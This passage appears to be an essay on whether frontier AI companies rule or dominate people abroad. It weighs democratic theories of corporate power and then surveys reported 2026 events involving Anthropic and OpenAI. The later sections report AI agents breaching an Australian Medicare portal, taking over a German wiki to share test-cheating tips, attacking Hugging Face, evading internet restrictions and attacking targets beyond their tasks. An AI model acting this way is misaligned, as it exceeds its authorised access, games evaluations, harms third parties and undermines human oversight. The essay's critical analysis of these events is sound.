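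Pettit objects that on this theory good will alone can solve the problem. His example is Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If the law gave Torvald power over Nora but he regretted it and never used it, the theory implies that she would no longer be his inferior, yet he could still change his mind. The same would be true of directors who took great care over their model.

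Pettit is more convincing about Nora than about the farmer. Nora lives with a man the law has put in charge of her, whereas the farmer's only connection to the directors is the danger they pose to him. But his not knowing about them hardly counts in their favour. Suppose he learned ten years later that they had decided by one vote to accept a risk to his hospital. He could reasonably object even if nobody had ever attacked the hospital. Kolodny could agree, and say that the farmer was objecting to their recklessness rather than to their rule.

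### What a dominated person is owed

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that the farmer is owed a say. People who think only a ruler's subjects should have a vote can accept that the company dominates him and still deny him a vote, if they think being a subject takes more than being under someone's unchecked power.

Pettit proposes different remedies for private and public domination. When one private party dominates another, the state should pass laws that limit the stronger party's power or give the weaker one better protection. For example, a law can free workers from an employer's power to fire them for political speech without giving them a vote on the rest of the firm's business. The state's own power needs popular control, including elections and the right to challenge officials in court. If the company counts as a private party, the farmer is owed enforceable limits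 on what it may do to him. Pettit's reasoning suggests that the farmer is owed a share of control only if the company's power is more like a state's.

Who sets the limits also matters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Lovett argued in his earlier work that public, reliably enforced rules reduce domination even if the people under them had no part in making them. He imagined a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. On this view, strict American rules on releasing dangerous models could free the farmer from the directors' whims, even if Americans had written the rules for their own benefit. But a group can dominate people through well-enforced rules that only its own members may change, as white Americans did under racial segregation. If Americans could repeal the rules without consulting anyone in Bolivia, the rules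 would protect the farmer from the company but leave him dependent on American voters.

Pettit offers a test for whether popular control of a state is good enough. People who lose by a decision, such as residents who get a prison near their homes, should have good reason to see it as tough luck rather than the result of officials' hostility or indifference. The farmer would have no such reason unless the release had been decided under a system that gave his interests real weight. If the directors had never considered hospitals outside the United States, their indifference would be part of the reason he was in danger.

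Maheshwari and Nyholm ask for more than legal limits. They doubt that compensation is enough, since the same company can remain in control of the danger after paying it. They suggest giving people a role in decisions about the risks they face, but leave open what that role would look like. Macdonald asks for more still. She thinks the people under public power must be able to take part in justifying it, so it isn't enough that the directors could justify their power to the farmer if he asked.

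A vote would give the farmer little control by himself, since he would share it with everyone whose hospital the model might endanger. Citizens of a large democracy also have little individual control, but Pettit argues that they can control their government together through a constitution, elections and courts. The people whom the San Francisco company endangers have no such means of acting together across borders. Macdonald treats building these institutions as a goal of democratic reform, not a precondition for it. On her view, the lack of a body in which the farmer could speak is not a reason to deny him a say.

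## The case that companies affect outsiders without ruling them

If a mining company's dam burst and buried a village, most people would say that the company had been reckless, that it owed the survivors a great deal, and perhaps that its directors belonged in prison. Hardly anyone would say that it had been governing the villagers. On this view, even a very grave harm doesn't amount to rule, so the farmer in Bolivia could have a very serious complaint against the San Francisco company even though it had never ruled him.

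The best statement of this view comes from a debate about who should vote in a democratic firm. Philosophers who want companies to answer to their workers, as a democratic state answers to its citizens, have to say whether anyone else should vote. They usually appeal to one of two principles. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision substantially affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, all and only those subject to a rule or decision should. A large company may command a few thousand people and affect many millions, so the choice of principle greatly changes who would vote.

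### Why start with the reasons for a vote

González-Ricoy and Magaña think the general debate about democratic electorates has reached a stalemate, and they try to avoid it by asking why a company should be democratic. If elections are valuable because they protect people from abuses of power, the right electorate is the one that protects them best. They see both principles as middle-level rules that need a deeper value to justify them. The likely values, such as autonomy or freedom from domination, are those people already cite to defend democracy.

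Some theories of workplace democracy concern boredom and bullying at work, and others concern pay gaps, pollution or human rights. González-Ricoy and Magaña find that nearly all of them aim to curb objectionable corporate power. They add a second aim, efficiency, which they think philosophers have neglected. If a democratic firm produced goods less efficiently than independent contractors could, there would be no reason to have a firm. They cite a 2021 review by Jäger and colleagues, who found that worker directors have no effect, or a slightly positive one, on productivity and profitability. That result is much more favorable than the 26 percent loss of shareholder value that Cowen cites, though the two measure different things.

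González-Ricoy and Magaña also narrow the question to whether outsiders should share final authority over a firm's aims, products and mergers, as workers in a democratic firm would. They do not deny that a company should consult outsiders, which some worker cooperatives already do through advisory committees.

Efficiency is not an entirely neutral test. González-Ricoy and Magaña point out that efficient firms benefit society as a whole through lower prices and economic growth. But little of that benefit may reach a person in another country who bears part of the risk, and the firm's ability to produce more cheaply than contractors gives him no obvious reason to accept that risk.

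### A price cut that costs 200 jobs

Critics' main objection to the all-affected principle is that it would give a company's competitors a vote. In a hypothetical example, two firms sell the same water pump for $100. The larger firm finds a cheaper way to make it and cuts the price to $85. The rival can't make a pump for less than $95, so it closes and its 200 workers lose their jobs. Each loses $20,000 in wages before finding other work, or $4 million in total. The 50,000 people who buy a pump each year save $15 each, or $750,000 a year in total.

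The price cut affects the 200 workers more than anyone else, so under the all-affected principle they should have a say in it. Whether that would help them depends on how the firm counted votes. If each person had one vote, the customers would outnumber the workers by 250 to one, leaving aside the larger firm's own workers and owners. If influence were instead proportional to what each person stood to gain or lose in the first year, the 200 workers would hold about 84 percent of it and could stop the price cut, although the customers' total savings would overtake the workers' losses in the sixth year. Firms would seldom lower prices if they needed their rivals' permission.

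The larger firm has seriously harmed the 200 workers, but it does not govern them, because it has never told them to do anything. They took orders from the rival's managers until the rival closed, so if any company was their private government, it was the rival.

Philipp Stehr, whose *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy* is the main defence of the all-affected principle for companies, largely accepts this consequence. He thinks that applying the principle consistently gives an argument for replacing the market with democratic planning. He also argues that an electorate of everyone affected could limit its own powers, for example by leaving decisions about shifts at a Hungarian factory to the workers there. In the same way, it could vote to keep rivals off one another's boards.

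González-Ricoy and Magaña reply that a democratic vote can have an undemocratic result. If women should have the vote, excluding them is undemocratic even if an electorate that includes women votes for it. This reply is right about permanent exclusion but less convincing if the excluded can reopen the matter, since parliaments often hand decisions to committees and can take them back. A firm's rivals, however, would then always have a right to decide whether they could vote on its prices, which is hardly simpler than giving them that vote.

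González-Ricoy and Magaña also raise an objection that does not depend on markets being good. If a worker cooperative that you hoped to trade with signs a contract with somebody else, your interests may suffer badly, but you had no claim to a vote on the contract. They suggest that the principle would be more plausible if it covered only people whose interests a decision *objectionably* affects, though they leave open which effects are objectionable.

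Two variations on the pump example show what this amendment does and doesn't settle. In the first, the larger firm sells pumps at a loss until the rival closes, then raises the price to $130. The 200 workers now have a much stronger complaint, and competition law in many countries forbids this kind of pricing, but the larger firm still hasn't given them an order. In the second, the larger firm tells the rival's directors to stop selling to hospitals or face a price war that will ruin them. They obey, the price stays at $100 and all 200 workers keep their jobs. The larger firm does much less damage in this version, but it most resembles a government here because it gives others orders and threatens to punish them if they refuse.

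### Having somebody else's goals

González-Ricoy and Magaña think the amended principle still has a gap because it measures only how badly a decision affects people. They think a company's power over its workers differs in kind from its power over everyone else. Pollution can make it harder for a neighbour to live a healthy life, but that remains her goal, whereas a manager can tell a worker what goals to pursue, and his goals then replace hers while she is at work. Robin Archer, an earlier defender of workplace democracy, also thought that only employees should have a vote, because only they are under the company's direction.

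The contrast fits the engineer and the farmer. If the engineer's manager assigns her to the dangerous model, finishing it becomes her job whether she likes it or not. The farmer still wants a good harvest and a hospital that works, though the company may make it harder for him to have the hospital.

However, replacing people's goals can't be what separates governing them from merely affecting them. González-Ricoy and Magaña themselves cite Kolodny's observation that a liberal state doesn't assign goals to its citizens either. If governing meant replacing people's goals, an employer would govern its staff but a liberal state would not govern its citizens. The state and the employer both issue rules and expect people to obey them, so the case that companies affect outsiders without ruling them has to rest on rules.

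González-Ricoy and Magaña have a better argument, based on remedies, for treating workers differently from outsiders. Like Anderson, they start from Coase's point that a manager's authority has to be open-ended. They infer that the law can't spell out in advance what a manager may ask without removing the reason to have a firm. That leaves workers exposed to abuse, and a share in running the company protects them where detailed rules can't. A company's power over outsiders isn't essential to it in this way, so a legislature can ban a chemical or break up a monopoly without removing the reason to have a firm.

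### Subjects who are not employees

The all-subjected principle captures what is special about workers, but it depends on what "subject" means. On the legal reading, people are subject to rules that claim to bind them, and on the practical reading, to threats that can make them comply. González-Ricoy and Magaña test the two readings by imagining a rich citizen of the European Union who can move to another member state at no cost. Her government takes away her vote on the grounds that she can always escape its laws. She seems to have a good complaint, which favours the legal reading.

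Some people who are not employees are subjects too. About a third of self-employed people in the EU depend on one client much as an employee depends on an employer, and González-Ricoy and Magaña would give them a vote on either reading. A supplier with only one possible customer may have to make whatever that customer demands. Residents may have to sell their homes to a company that threatens to move its factory away if they refuse. The supplier and the residents count as subjects only on the practical reading, and even then, González-Ricoy and Magaña suspect that competition law and industrial policy would help them more than votes would.

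They lean towards the legal reading. That makes it too easy for a company to have no subjects outside its staff, since it need only avoid claiming authority over anyone else. It also implies that nobody told the residents who sold their homes what to do, which would surprise them. Macdonald's objection about the secretive tyranny also applies, because whether a power needed democratic control would depend on its form.

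The practical reading is therefore the fairer test for outsiders, but the farmer's case doesn't meet it either. The company hasn't threatened him, and nothing he could do would count as complying. One could still object that the economic system coerces him by leaving him dependent on software that foreigners can break, but González-Ricoy and Magaña answer that a claim of this kind would be against whoever makes the system's rules, such as states or the World Trade Organization, not a single firm.

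### What they concede to people a company harms

González-Ricoy and Magaña admit that it would be a serious objection to their view if it let companies get away with harming outsiders. They make three concessions:

- Outsiders can have a complaint as strong as the workers' complaint, and sometimes a stronger one. It has a different source, because the company limits what outsiders can do but does not direct them.
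- The all-subjected principle is not enough by itself. It needs help, either from separate principles of justice or from the amended all-affected principle.
- Justice may sometimes call for giving outsiders representation in a company, from the shop floor to the board. It may also call for bans, competition law, or rules that make firms pay for the damage they do.

They conclude that their position "need not entirely preclude" including outsiders but does "speak against" it. They do not concede that harmed outsiders are under the company's authority, or that a vote is normally the right remedy. They prefer principles of justice to the amended all-affected principle because justice allows a choice of remedies, whereas the amended principle always prescribes the same one. Adding more groups to the board would also make agreement harder and leave managers without a single measure of success.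 Each group would find it harder to tell whether the managers were serving it. They don't regard any of these drawbacks as decisive.

Other philosophers have made similar points about states. Fung and Gray report Joseph Carens's view that the most important questions about immigration concern what may be done to migrants, and only secondarily who decides. They also report Anna Stilz's points that minorities may lack the votes to protect themselves, and that people in a continental or global electorate may lack the information to vote in their own interests. Both points count against giving the farmer a vote in the San Francisco company. He would be one of perhaps a billion voters, most of whom have better hospitals than his, and he might well prefer an enforceable right not to have his hospital endangered.

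But a right needs somebody to enforce it. Environmental law works well against a polluting incinerator because the neighbours usually live under the government that writes the law, and can vote against that government if the law is bad. The farmer's government can't regulate the company. González-Ricoy and Magaña's preferred remedy still makes sense for him, but on their account he would have to get it from officials he can't vote for or against. Their argument that a vote in the company is unnecessary is therefore weaker for him than for the neighbours.

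### The case for letting outsiders in

Opponents of this view think it puts too much weight on orders. In *Participation in the Workplace*, Moriarty (2010) considers two common arguments for giving employees a say, one based on their interests and one on their autonomy. He argues that both support giving a say to some suppliers and members of the local community at least as strongly as to certain employees. As González-Ricoy and Magaña summarise his point about autonomy, if a boss who answers to nobody compromises his workers' self-government, then a company that abandons a region or releases toxic fumes without answering to the people who live there compromises theirs.

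A well-paid programmer with three job offers may be less at her boss's mercy than a small town is at the mercy of its only large employer. Moriarty (2014), in *The Connection between Stakeholder Theory and Stakeholder Democracy*, goes further. He argues that because stakeholder theorists hold that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the company, they should also support giving all of those people control over its board. His argument is instrumental, based on the results of such control rather than a right to it.

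Stehr argues that subjection is the wrong thing to look for in a company. A state has a formal relation to everyone in its territory, so a principle based on its laws will cover most of what it does to people. A company has formal authority only over people who have signed a certain kind of contract, but it can have power without authority. His simplest example is a steel factory that leaves its gates open for ventilation and fills the neighbourhood with noise. Companies also have power over governments they have no authority over. German carmakers successfully lobbied their government to block stricter EU emission rules, and Apple obtained an enormous tax break from the Irish government.

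The lobbying examples support his argument less than the factory example does. They show companies influencing rulers, and a voter who dislikes the result can blame those rulers. The factory's neighbours have a complaint against the factory itself, but it is about noise, and a noise law could settle it.

Stehr has a stronger answer to the objection that the all-affected principle would reach into everyone's private life. People may make choices that hurt others because they have a right to run their own lives. Companies have no such right of their own, and legal privileges such as limited liability let them grow far more powerful than any individual, so their decisions need justification much sooner. This answers Nozick's example of the jilted suitors well, but it answers the example of the cooperative less well, because the cooperative's members do have a right to run their own lives, which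 includes choosing whom to work with.

Taken literally, Stehr's principle would give everyone on Earth a vote in any company whose emissions change the climate. He treats this as an ideal that institutions should approach as closely as practical, and allows compensation or regulation where a vote is impossible. He mentions a compromise that would give votes to people under contract and protect everyone else by regulation. González-Ricoy and Magaña could accept that arrangement, so they and Stehr disagree mostly about whether regulation on the farmer's behalf is all he is owed or a poor substitute for a vote.

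Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, makes the all-affected principle less demanding by requiring influence rather than a vote. People should be able to influence any organisation whose decisions "regularly or deeply" affect their important interests. Influence can be active or passive, and direct or indirect. A worker influences her wages actively and directly when she bargains with her employer, and actively but indirectly when she votes for a politician who raises the minimum wage. She influences them passively when a generous welfare system means she can afford to turn down a bad offer, or when her community looks down on mean employers. One of these routes may be enough to satisfy the principle.

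Fung thinks it would be natural to give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them, but he leaves the details for later. The pump example shows how much those details matter. He also expects who has influence to change as an organisation's effects change. If one town starts building power plants that poison the next, the second town's residents gain a claim to influence the first town's decisions. This is sensible for power plants, which a town can close, but it works badly for a model that attackers can copy, because the farmer would gain his claim too late to use it.

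The philosopher Carol Gould argues that people who take part in a shared activity, such as the staff of a firm, should decide together how to run it. She thinks people outside it should have some input when its decisions seriously affect them, especially when their basic human rights are at stake. Fung and Gray quote her as saying that this protection of outsiders is the main purpose of the all-affected principle, and that the input need not amount to "fully equal participation rights". Gould agrees with González-Ricoy and Magaña that workers have a distinct claim, but she thinks outsiders are owed input as well as protection.

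A case that Fung and Gray take from Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich shows why giving affected outsiders a hearing might matter. The Gates Foundation spent about $100 million fighting AIDS in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant and maternal mortality rose. Some critics argue that the foundation's higher pay drew doctors and nurses away from ordinary care. The foundation meant well and gave no orders to pregnant women, but the women might have told it something useful if it had asked them.

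### Orders, or power without fixed limits

Both sides think a company can gravely wrong outsiders, and both accept regulation as a practical remedy. They disagree about whether power requires a democratic response only when it involves giving orders, or whether other, less familiar kinds of power require one too.

González-Ricoy and Magaña's own argument about remedies favours the broader answer. They want workers to have a vote because managers' authority has to be open-ended, so rules written in advance can't contain it. That reason should cover any power over people's important interests that advance rules can't contain, whether or not it works through orders. It doesn't cover the noise from a steel factory, since a law can set a limit in decibels. The power to release a new AI model is closer to managers' authority. A legislature can require tests, but nobody can say now what the next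 model will be able to do, so somebody will have to use judgment each time.

That person need not be a director or the farmer himself. Governments already let regulators decide on each new medicine by weighing the evidence, and patients accept this without sitting on drug companies' boards. But the regulators answer, if indirectly, to representatives the patients elect. The argument shows that somebody accountable to the farmer should have a part in the decision, but not that the farmer should have a vote in the company.

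It also doesn't show that the company rules him. The pump example suggests that unchecked discretion over somebody's safety isn't in itself a kind of rule, though theorists of domination would say it is. The larger firm governed its rival's directors, who obeyed a threat and kept their business, in a way that it never governed the 200 workers who lost their jobs. Orders seem to be a fairly good guide to who is being governed, though a poor one to who deserves a say.

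### Who would get a vote

Every account gives the engineer a say. If she can find another job so easily that she doesn't fear dismissal, she might not count as subject to the firm on the practical reading, but she still does on the legal one. González-Ricoy and Magaña also note that having a say makes mobile workers more likely to stay and learn skills the firm needs.

The German subscriber is a harder case than either side allows. In Stehr's view, customers are not subjects, because a contract of sale fixes exactly what each party owes and the seller cannot give further instructions. But if a chatbot company can rewrite its terms of use after the subscriber has accepted them, he is a subject in a small way by Stehr's own test. He might reasonably ask for a say in the terms, but he gains no special claim over the release of the model.

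González-Ricoy and Magaña would apply a rule of justice to the case of the administrator in Kenya, perhaps one requiring the company to offer the defensive tool to any hospital on fair terms. Gould's approach would have the company hear from hospitals like hers before choosing which ones to supply. She can't rely on bargaining for the tool. In Fung and Gray's summary, Thomas Christiano argues that the party with more at stake in a deal usually has less power over its terms.

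González-Ricoy and Magaña leave the farmer out of the electorate, while Stehr includes him along with a large part of humanity. Gould's account says he should have some input, since losing his hospital would threaten a basic human right. On Fung's account he should have influence, and he might get a little without doing anything himself, if doctors' groups campaigned for hospitals like his or the directors feared a scandal. But Fung adds that influence differs from democratic control. People under a dictator also have some influence, because the dictator knows they may overthrow him if he goes too far.

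## What frontier AI companies have decided for people abroad

The San Francisco company is fictional, but two real companies there, Anthropic and OpenAI, faced several of its choices in 2026. Each had a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software, and had to decide who could use the model. OpenAI also had to decide when to stop training new models and how soon to tell foreigners that its systems had entered their computers.

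### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to sell to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws in their software before attackers found them. *Les USA veulent garder la main sur Claude Mythos*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, lists eleven partners from the launch, all of them American. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them.

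Banks abroad wanted the same chance. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that every institution should have the model, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. In April, anonymous sources expected European banks to get it within days or weeks, according to Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos*, but none had it when the eurozone's finance ministers met on 4 May. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, however, warned that giving many firms the model at once could endanger the financial system, because attacks might overwhelm the teams that respond to them.

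In late April, Anthropic proposed giving roughly 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model, and White House officials told the company they opposed the plan, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. The officials were concerned about security, but some also worried that Anthropic would run short of computing power and that the government's own use of the model would suffer. If the worry about computing power counted for much, foreign applicants were waiting partly to protect American agencies' use of the model.

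On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had worked with the US government and the security industry before expanding, and that an attack on any new partner's software could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

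The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, eight of them in Europe and none in Africa or Latin America. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists them from a TechCrunch report. TechCrunch described the countries as friendly to the United States. The new partners reportedly included NATO, Samsung and the payments network Swift, but Arora (2026) notes in *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access worldwide, adds India and 14 other countries* that Anthropic has not confirmed the full list.

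Choosing partners this way favours large countries and large companies. Bolivia has about 12 million people, so an attack that shut every hospital there would affect far fewer than 100 million people. However, Anthropic gave that figure as an estimate, not a minimum, and many partners maintain software that other countries use. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. A hospital in Kenya benefits whenever a partner repairs software the hospital runs, even if nobody there has heard of the programme.

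Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. This part of the programme comes closest to governing on Hale's test, because a foreign water company had to comply or go without the model. In its announcement, Anthropic promises further expansions overseas but describes no way to appeal against being left out.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, on general sale. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a US government order to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply,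 Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* reports. It could not quickly tell which customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a flaw it considered minor. It disagreed with the order but obeyed it. Foreign customers lost access to the models without warning, and the explanation they received was Anthropic's guess at the government's reasons.

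The order did not mention the older Mythos Preview, and Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept access to it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned on the day of the order that it would no longer get access. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* infers that Anthropic judged each organisation separately in light of the American restrictions, but adds that nobody outside the company knows the exact criteria.

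The EU could object in ways that a single hospital cannot. The European Commission warned that US export controls on Anthropic should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen raised the ban with the Trump administration and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026).

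American organisations still came first. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, more than 100 of them according to a source in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026). Washington lifted the wider controls some weeks after imposing them. Fried writes in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that it reportedly did so after Anthropic agreed to strengthen safeguards and show the government future models before release. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). European pressure may have helped, but the dates alone cannot show that it did.

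The US government also asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners first. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety rules. Axios reported that OpenAI would restrict the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Two days later the company began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It says it plans to offer less restricted versions to more organisations over time, but as with Glasswing, the company decides who gets access.

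At least one foreign public body, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported on 28 September that the model had attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks took place entirely in simulation, and the released version has safeguards that the tested one lacked. Most foreign publics had no expert body examining the danger for them. Britain did, but the institute has no power to block a release, and the results came out 25 days after the rollout began.

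### An Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an AI agent, a system that works through a task by itself, to research medical spending as part of an evaluation. The agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public government data. OpenAI's review found no sign that it had reached patients' records, and Australian officials also reported no evidence that it had.

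Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates, most of which come from papers tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. The breach happened on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

- **19 June:** The agent enters the portal early in the morning, Australian time.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of past runs.
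- **10 September:** OpenAI e-mails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff notice the e-mail almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The responsible minister's team tells the prime minister's office.
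- **24 September:** Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, tells the public.

OpenAI decided to run an agent without the safeguards its public models usually have, though it did not decide to enter the portal. It waited at least 29 days after learning of the breach before telling anyone in Australia. The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened, and the government was responsible for the last 14 days of the delay. Ministers' staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, and the agency's security chief said he would ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

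Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that an Australian Senate inquiry wrote to Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asking them to appear. A separate parliamentary committee on AI held a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to attend, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

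Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and now thought it better to report early with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's e-mail. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said staff had treated the matter as a technical problem and looked for technical contacts. It also reports that OpenAI now monitors models in training as they run. OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

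By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. Kwon said the company would welcome a law requiring AI companies to report such incidents. The government was considering one, and was also reviewing whether the Medicare breach had broken existing law. By late November it was planning AI safety legislation for 2027. Australians received an apology, a change in the company's practice and perhaps a law later. Even with an elected government to press their case, they could not get the head of the company to come and answer questions.

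People in Germany learned in a less orderly way that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it to share tips with one another on cheating in tests. OpenAI knew about this for weeks before Reuters made it public, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say in its later statement when it had learned of the incident. OpenAI did concede that its disclosure practices "need to expand", and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, in a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

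OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia within days of the wiki story. The story may have hastened the e-mail, or OpenAI may have been about to send it anyway. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

### When to pause

Decisions about how fast to train new models affect everyone those models could harm or help. In July 2026 OpenAI found that a large group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained the following month in *Path to Astra*.

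A second pause followed in September. On 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet use, and OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September the company had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced this pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government sites over the summer. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

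As far as public reports show, OpenAI asked no foreign government or public before any of these decisions. In September it said it was working with dozens of regulators around the world on unintended behaviour by AI, but discussing incidents with them is different from asking whether training should continue. Even the employees who signed July's open letter only put their view on record.

A worried outsider would probably have welcomed all of these decisions, and shelving the release looks like what the farmer in Bolivia would want the San Francisco directors to do. But he would still depend on OpenAI's judgment about when its safeguards were good enough. Others abroad, such as a security team in Nairobi, might have preferred a better model sooner, and they had no more influence over the pause than the farmer did.

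### Clinics that depend on a model

In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. It covers several African countries, beginning with Rwanda. The tools are meant to help short-staffed clinics and may well save lives.

In *Global health suffers when corporate AI sovereigns reign*, Caplan and Mateen warn that a health system that uses a frontier AI model for triage, scans or clinical advice cannot easily switch to another. It comes to depend on a chain of suppliers that it does not control and could not rebuild. A handful of mostly American companies make the leading models, a few more run the data centres, and Nvidia makes 80 to 90 percent of the chips used for training. Caplan and Mateen think that early gifts from the companies that stand to benefit make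 the problem worse.

The argument is a forecast, and it can be overstated. Clinics in poor countries already rely on imported medicines, and a nurse who loses a piece of software can go back to printed guidelines if she still knows how to use them. Dependence would be serious if clinics hired or trained fewer staff because they had the model. That could happen without OpenAI or the foundation intending any harm.

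The events of 12 June suggest how people could lose access to a model. A French advisory council that Fried quotes called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch", meaning that a foreign power could turn off a technology Europe relied on. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a service that could switch to one of them would have been disrupted for a weekend but would not have collapsed. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal warns that companies could themselves cut off weaker states over a dispute about taxes or regulation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have done this.

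A patient at one of these clinics would be an outsider, since the clinic would use the tool and she might never hear of OpenAI. She is better placed than the farmer in one respect, because her government works with the programme and can bargain over its terms before the clinics rely on it.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who decided | Whom it reached abroad | Notice | Could they contest it? | What followed |
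|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April to June | Anthropic, after the White House opposed an earlier expansion | Banks, governments and infrastructure operators | Public announcements | No known appeal. European ministers lobbied | About 150 more organisations got access |
| Order of 12 June | The US government. Anthropic complied by shutting off everyone | Foreign users of both new models, and ENISA | None | Through diplomacy | Washington lifted the controls within weeks. ENISA had Mythos 5 by September |
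| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities | OpenAI | Organisations outside its group of testers | Public announcement | No known appeal | OpenAI plans to widen access |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI ran the agent and chose when to report the breach | Services Australia and the Australian public | An e-mail after 83 days, a public statement after 97 | Parliament questioned an executive | Apology, faster reporting, legal review |
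| German wiki | OpenAI ran the agents and did not promptly disclose what they had done | The wiki's writers and readers | A Reuters report, weeks after OpenAI knew | No known route | A promise of fuller disclosure |
| Training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Anyone the models could harm or help | Announcements and press reports afterwards | No | OpenAI will resume when it is confident in its safeguards |
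| Horizon 1000 in Rwanda | OpenAI and the Gates Foundation, working with Rwanda's government | Patients at the clinics | Public announcement | Through their government | Nothing yet to remedy |

Three of these cases had already harmed people abroad. OpenAI's agents intruded on the Australian portal and the German wiki, and the order of 12 June took away models that foreign customers were using. The known damage was modest. Services Australia lost control of some non-public files, spent days investigating and had to take the portal offline. No patient is known to have suffered. ENISA spent the summer without a tool it wanted, but no public evidence shows that an attack succeeded because of the delay.

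The other decisions left people with a risk, or with less protection than they might have had. OpenAI released a model it considered critical in cybersecurity, with safeguards that might fail. Some hospitals did not get the best defensive tools, and Rwanda may come to rely on a service it cannot replace. The farmer's complaint is also about risk, since no attack has touched his hospital. The apology and the parliamentary questions both came after an intrusion. People who only faced a risk got an announcement at most, so foreign governments could question a company much more easily once something had gone wrong.

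These cases are a poor sample. The public knows about the Medicare breach because OpenAI reported it, and about the wiki because Reuters did. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar incidents went unnoticed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents, but only a few of those are public. A company that searches its records and discloses what it finds will also look worse than one that never searches. Anthropic told the Sydney hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. Seven cases involving two companies provide little evidence about Google and none about developers in China.

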